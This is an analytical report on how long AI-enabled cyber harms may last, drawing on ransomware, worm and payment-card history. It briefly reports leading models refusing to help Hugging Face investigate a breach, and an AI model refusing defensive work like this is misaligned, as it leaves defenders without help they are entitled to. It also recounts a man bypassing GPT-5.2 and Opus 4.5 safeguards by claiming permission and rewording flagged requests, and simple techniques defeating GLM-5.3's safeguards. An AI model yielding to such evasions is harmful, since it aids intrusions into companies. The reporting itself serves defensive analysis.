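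Other causes of delay remain. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes alliance published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), urging organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new, so they evidently think many organisations have not followed all of it, even after the ransomware years. The NCSC has also said that many organisations fail to follow best practice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

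The agencies warned that AI will transform attack and defence within months, but they did not estimate how long the harm will last.

### Windows worms and chip cards

We can't tell from ransomware alone whether six years is typical. Windows network worms and copied payment cards are useful comparisons, because defenders eventually reduced both and the remedies existed well before most people used them.

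A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected more than 350,000 servers in less than a day, about a month after Microsoft released a fix. Slammer followed in January 2003, six months after its fix. Blaster, in August 2003, and Sasser, in spring 2004, each appeared less than a month after their fixes. In August 2004, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on its firewall by default, which blocked the connections these worms needed. Large worms then became much rarer, so defenders took about three years to adapt.

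They did not disappear, though. Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008, and in May 2017 WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. According to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), WannaCry reached an estimated 3–16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because of a kill switch in its code. It moved between networks without human help, so fast automated attacks existed long before AI agents.

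American payment cards took much longer to fix. Criminals can copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card, but a chip creates a new code for each payment, so a copied stripe doesn't work where the shop requires the chip. Britain had largely switched to chips by early 2006. In the United States, thieves began stealing card data from the retailer TJX in 2005 and took at least 45 million card numbers. But banks and shops each had reason to let the other spend money first. In 2011 Visa announced that from October 2015, whichever side had not adopted chips would generally pay for fraud with counterfeit cards.

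Federal Reserve figures show that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, about ten years after the TJX theft. Over the same period, remote fraud, which includes online purchases, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud still went up. Ransomware gangs adapted in a similar way when they shifted from encrypting data to stealing it.

| Wave | Approximate lag | Who had to act |
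|---|---|---|
| Windows worms | 3 years | Mainly Microsoft, which could change a default setting |
| Ransomware, by criminals' income | 6 years | Insurers, police and many thousands of organisations |
| Copied payment cards in the US | 10 years | Thousands of banks and millions of shops |

Defenders seem to take longer to adapt when more organisations have to act, although three cases are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, cloud companies and software makers could shorten the AI harm window the most, because they can protect many customers without waiting for each one to act.

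All three cases are well known because the harm lasted for years. Few people study attacks that defenders stopped within weeks, so three to ten years is probably too long an estimate for a typical new capability. The estimate is more reliable for capabilities that still cause serious harm after their first year.

### Reasons to expect a shorter window

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, but they couldn't use ransomware to protect their own files. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, describes how defenders can use AI to harden systems and detect threats. British officials are already finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to uncover, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed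 most human professionals in certain tests of live company networks. A company could use such an agent to find its own weaknesses before criminals do.

Defenders may also get the best models first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and withheld it from the public. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). This helps only as far as maintainers fix the flaws, and they have fixed them much more slowly than AI has found them.

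Many of the institutions that defenders built to fight ransomware are ready to use against AI-enabled crime. Insurers ask about backups and multi-factor authentication, and police have experience infiltrating gangs. In June 2026, Operation Endgame disrupted SocGholish, a network that spread malware through fake software updates. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that police took down 106 servers and domains and cleaned 14,971 websites. But similar services have returned within three to six months, and Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn. Police can respond faster than they did in 2019, but they have to repeat these operations as services return.

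Some researchers approach the question through the *offence–defence balance*, or how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) examines how emerging AI capabilities could affect it. According to Computer Weekly, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, has written a paper on how far AI may be disturbing what had been a rough balance between the two.

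Even if AI eventually favours defenders, for example because developers can remove flaws before they release their software, it could still cause years of extra harm while older software remains in use. If AI permanently favoured attackers, the harm window might never close.

### The adaptation buffer

Early access to an AI capability helps defenders only until attackers catch up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time defenders have to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

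The buffer is temporary because the cost of matching any fixed level of AI performance falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She thinks proposals to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all, by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and adding safeguards, would require increasingly intrusive controls and work less and less well. She would rather use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive products and plan for recovery. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly recommends adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

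Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of openly available equivalents, and forecasters can do so by identifying a dangerous capability before it arrives, so that defenders start preparing sooner.

We can estimate the current buffer from how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, it matched leading models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also gives a four-month figure.

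A later estimate is slightly longer. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) examined GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, using the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. Together, the two estimates span four to seven months, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened since June.

The buffer may already have run out for the most dangerous ability. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and has an interest in stressing the risks of open models. Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as capable as leading models were before Mythos Preview, so it may have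 the same ability as Mythos Preview but be worse at it.

The gap is only a rough guide to how long defenders have, because open models may be further behind in practice than some tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open models keep up better on well-known tests than as agents in varied situations.

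But attackers don't always have to wait for an open model. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around the flags by rewording his requests. Where safeguards are this weak, the buffer ends the day a company releases a model to the public. Misusing closed models this way may be getting harder, since Anthropic reports that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against its own safeguarded models.

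Safeguards can also slow defenders down. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a breach in 2026, it used GLM-5.2 because leading American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Even a full buffer is short compared with how long most defences take to spread. Six months is enough to install many of the fixes that already exist, since organisations took a median of 43 days to fix the flaws on CISA's list in 2025. But it is only half the length of a typical insurance policy. If an effective response takes three years and defenders start preparing as soon as a capability appears, a six-month buffer still leaves two and a half years of raised harm:

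36 months − 6 months = 30 months

### Reasons to expect a longer window

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026, according to Martin, that attackers can give AI more freedom than defenders can. He began with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker's program can detect success because the exploit works or the malware sends back a signal. Automated systems are good at tasks with such clear results. Defensive work often lacks them, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

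Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, because a bad firewall rule can stop a company from working, while an attacker usually loses little when an attack fails. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Martin reports that the NCSC has published a framework for judging which defensive actions to automate, based on their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

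The argument is strongest for changes to running systems. Other defensive tasks have clear tests. Engineers can check whether a backup restores the files, and they can try a fix on a copy of a system before they install it. AI should therefore speed up finding flaws and writing fixes more than installing those fixes. More published fixes would then be waiting for installation while attackers study them.

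Attackers may not have to wait for the fix to reach users. Open-source projects often publish a change to their code before they release the update that contains it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such changes to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A user who installs every update on the first day would still be exposed. To close that gap, software makers would have to release updates faster or keep changes secret for longer.

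Small organisations will probably adapt last, as they did with ransomware. In May 2025 the NCSC warned that through 2027 and beyond, some systems will keep pace with AI-enabled threats but many won't. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Small businesses have even fewer staff than hospitals to make such changes, and most have no insurer pressing them to adapt.

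Capabilities may also change faster than defences. AISI tracks how long a cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold during a one-year insurance policy and about 200-fold in three years:

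2^(12 / 4.7) ≈ 6

2^(36 / 4.7) ≈ 200

Such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would give about a 23-fold increase in three years. Newer models have exceeded even the faster trend, but that may not last, and longer tasks don't translate directly into more harm. Still, a defence that takes three years to deploy will probably face much more capable attackers than its designers planned for.

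### If AI triples the number of attacks

AI could also overwhelm the response that has reduced criminals' income most clearly, which is victims' refusal to pay. Suppose AI triples the number of ransomware attacks and the average payment stays the same. To keep criminals' revenue level, the payment rate would have to fall by two-thirds from the 28% that Chainalysis reported for 2025:

28% / 3 ≈ 9%

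At that rate, for every 1,000 attacks in 2025, 280 victims paid and 720 refused. If attacks tripled to 3,000 and defenders kept the gangs' income flat by holding the number of paying victims at 280, 2,720 would refuse, almost four times as many. If each victim spent $1.7 million on recovery, the average in Sophos's 2026 survey, total recovery costs would still triple, from $1.7 billion to $5.1 billion.

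A payment rate of 9% is possible, since only about 2.5% of the victims of Cl0p's MOVEit campaign paid, but reaching it across all ransomware would probably take years. The share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025. At that average pace, a two-thirds cut takes about five and a half years. It could take longer now, because Coveware's rate barely changed over the following year, and the victims who still pay include those with the most to lose.

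The average payment might also change. If the number of victims tripled, but most of the extra victims were small businesses and the average payment halved, a payment rate of about 19% would keep revenue level.

### When harm windows overlap

The AI harm window may not have a single end date. Suppose a major new capability comes into wide use at the start of every year from 2026, and defenders need three years to bring the harm from each one back to its earlier level.

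| Capability in wide use from | Window closes | Windows open during the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2029 | 1 |
| 2027 | 2030 | 2 |
| 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| 2029 | 2032 | 3 |

From 2028 onwards, three windows are always open:

open windows = 3 years to respond / 1 year between capabilities = 3

Even if defenders dealt with the 2026 capability on schedule, the overall harm could continue without a break, because later capabilities would have opened new windows. The last window would close three years after the last major capability arrived, and nobody knows when that capability will arrive. A six-month buffer would shorten each window to two and a half years but still leave two or three open at any time. Windows would have gaps between them only if each lasted less than a year.

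This result holds only if every capability needs its own defence. The firewall in Windows XP blocked both the worms already spreading and many later ones, and MFA can block a login with a stolen password whether a person or an AI agent attempts it. If only one capability in three needed a new defence, a window would open every three years, just as the previous one closed. General defences, such as removing systems from the internet and keeping tested backups, are therefore more valuable when attacks change quickly. They also make up most of what the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

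### Spying, sabotage and biological misuse

Extortion data are a poor guide to other kinds of attack. Extortionists have to contact their victims, so victims usually learn about successful attacks. Payments leave a trail, and victims can make the crime less profitable by refusing to pay.

We can't use the ransomware record to estimate how long a harm window from AI-enabled spying would last, because nobody has a comparable measure of the harm from spying. Spies try to stay unnoticed, so a rise in known cases could mean more spying or better detection. Spying also involves no ransom that targets could refuse to pay.

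Saboteurs don't need to be paid, so financial sanctions and payment bans have little effect on them. Serious sabotage is also rare, which makes progress hard to detect. If such attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none in five years, even if defences had not improved at all:

e^(−5/10) ≈ 61%

Biological misuse needs different defences. Toner mentioned screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Restoring from backups can't reverse a pandemic, and biological attacks would do too much harm for society to learn from thousands of them, as it did with ransomware. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun, and pointed to OpenAI's finding that its models were close to giving them meaningful help.

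### Conditional ranges

The ranges below are this report's inferences from the evidence above, not published forecasts or the output of a statistical model. Each range estimates the time until harm begins a lasting fall, so the full harm window would be longer. The count starts at the beginning of 2026, except for a single flaw, where it starts when the fix comes out, and for deepfake fraud, where it starts in early 2024.

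| Kind of harm | Time until a lasting fall begins | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a single newly published flaw | Days to six months | A fix exists, and most organisations install it at least as fast as they did in 2025 |
| AI-enabled extortion of large organisations | 2–4 years | Attackers mostly exploit known weaknesses, insurers keep their requirements, and few new capabilities need a new defence |
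| AI-enabled extortion of small organisations | 4–8 years | Each organisation has to buy and manage its own defences |
| The same, with protection on by default | 2–4 years | Software and cloud companies turn on strong protections for their customers, and old systems leave use |
| Deepfake payment fraud | 3–10 years | The low end needs rules that make whoever can best prevent the fraud bear the loss; the high end assumes a long dispute over who pays |
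| Spying, sabotage and biological misuse | No estimate | Extortion data don't measure these harms |

The range for large organisations is roughly two to four years. This is the six-year ransomware lag minus the about three years that governments took to make the problem a priority, with a year either way for uncertainty. The range no longer applies if a major new capability arrives every year and most of these capabilities need their own defence, because a new window will open before the last one closes.

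The range for small organisations is the least certain. The number of ransomware victims, many of them small, has not fallen for long at any point in more than eight years, so there is no completed case on which to base an upper limit. The upper limit of eight years rests on the assumption that small firms will eventually get better protection through the software they already use, even if few of them seek it out.
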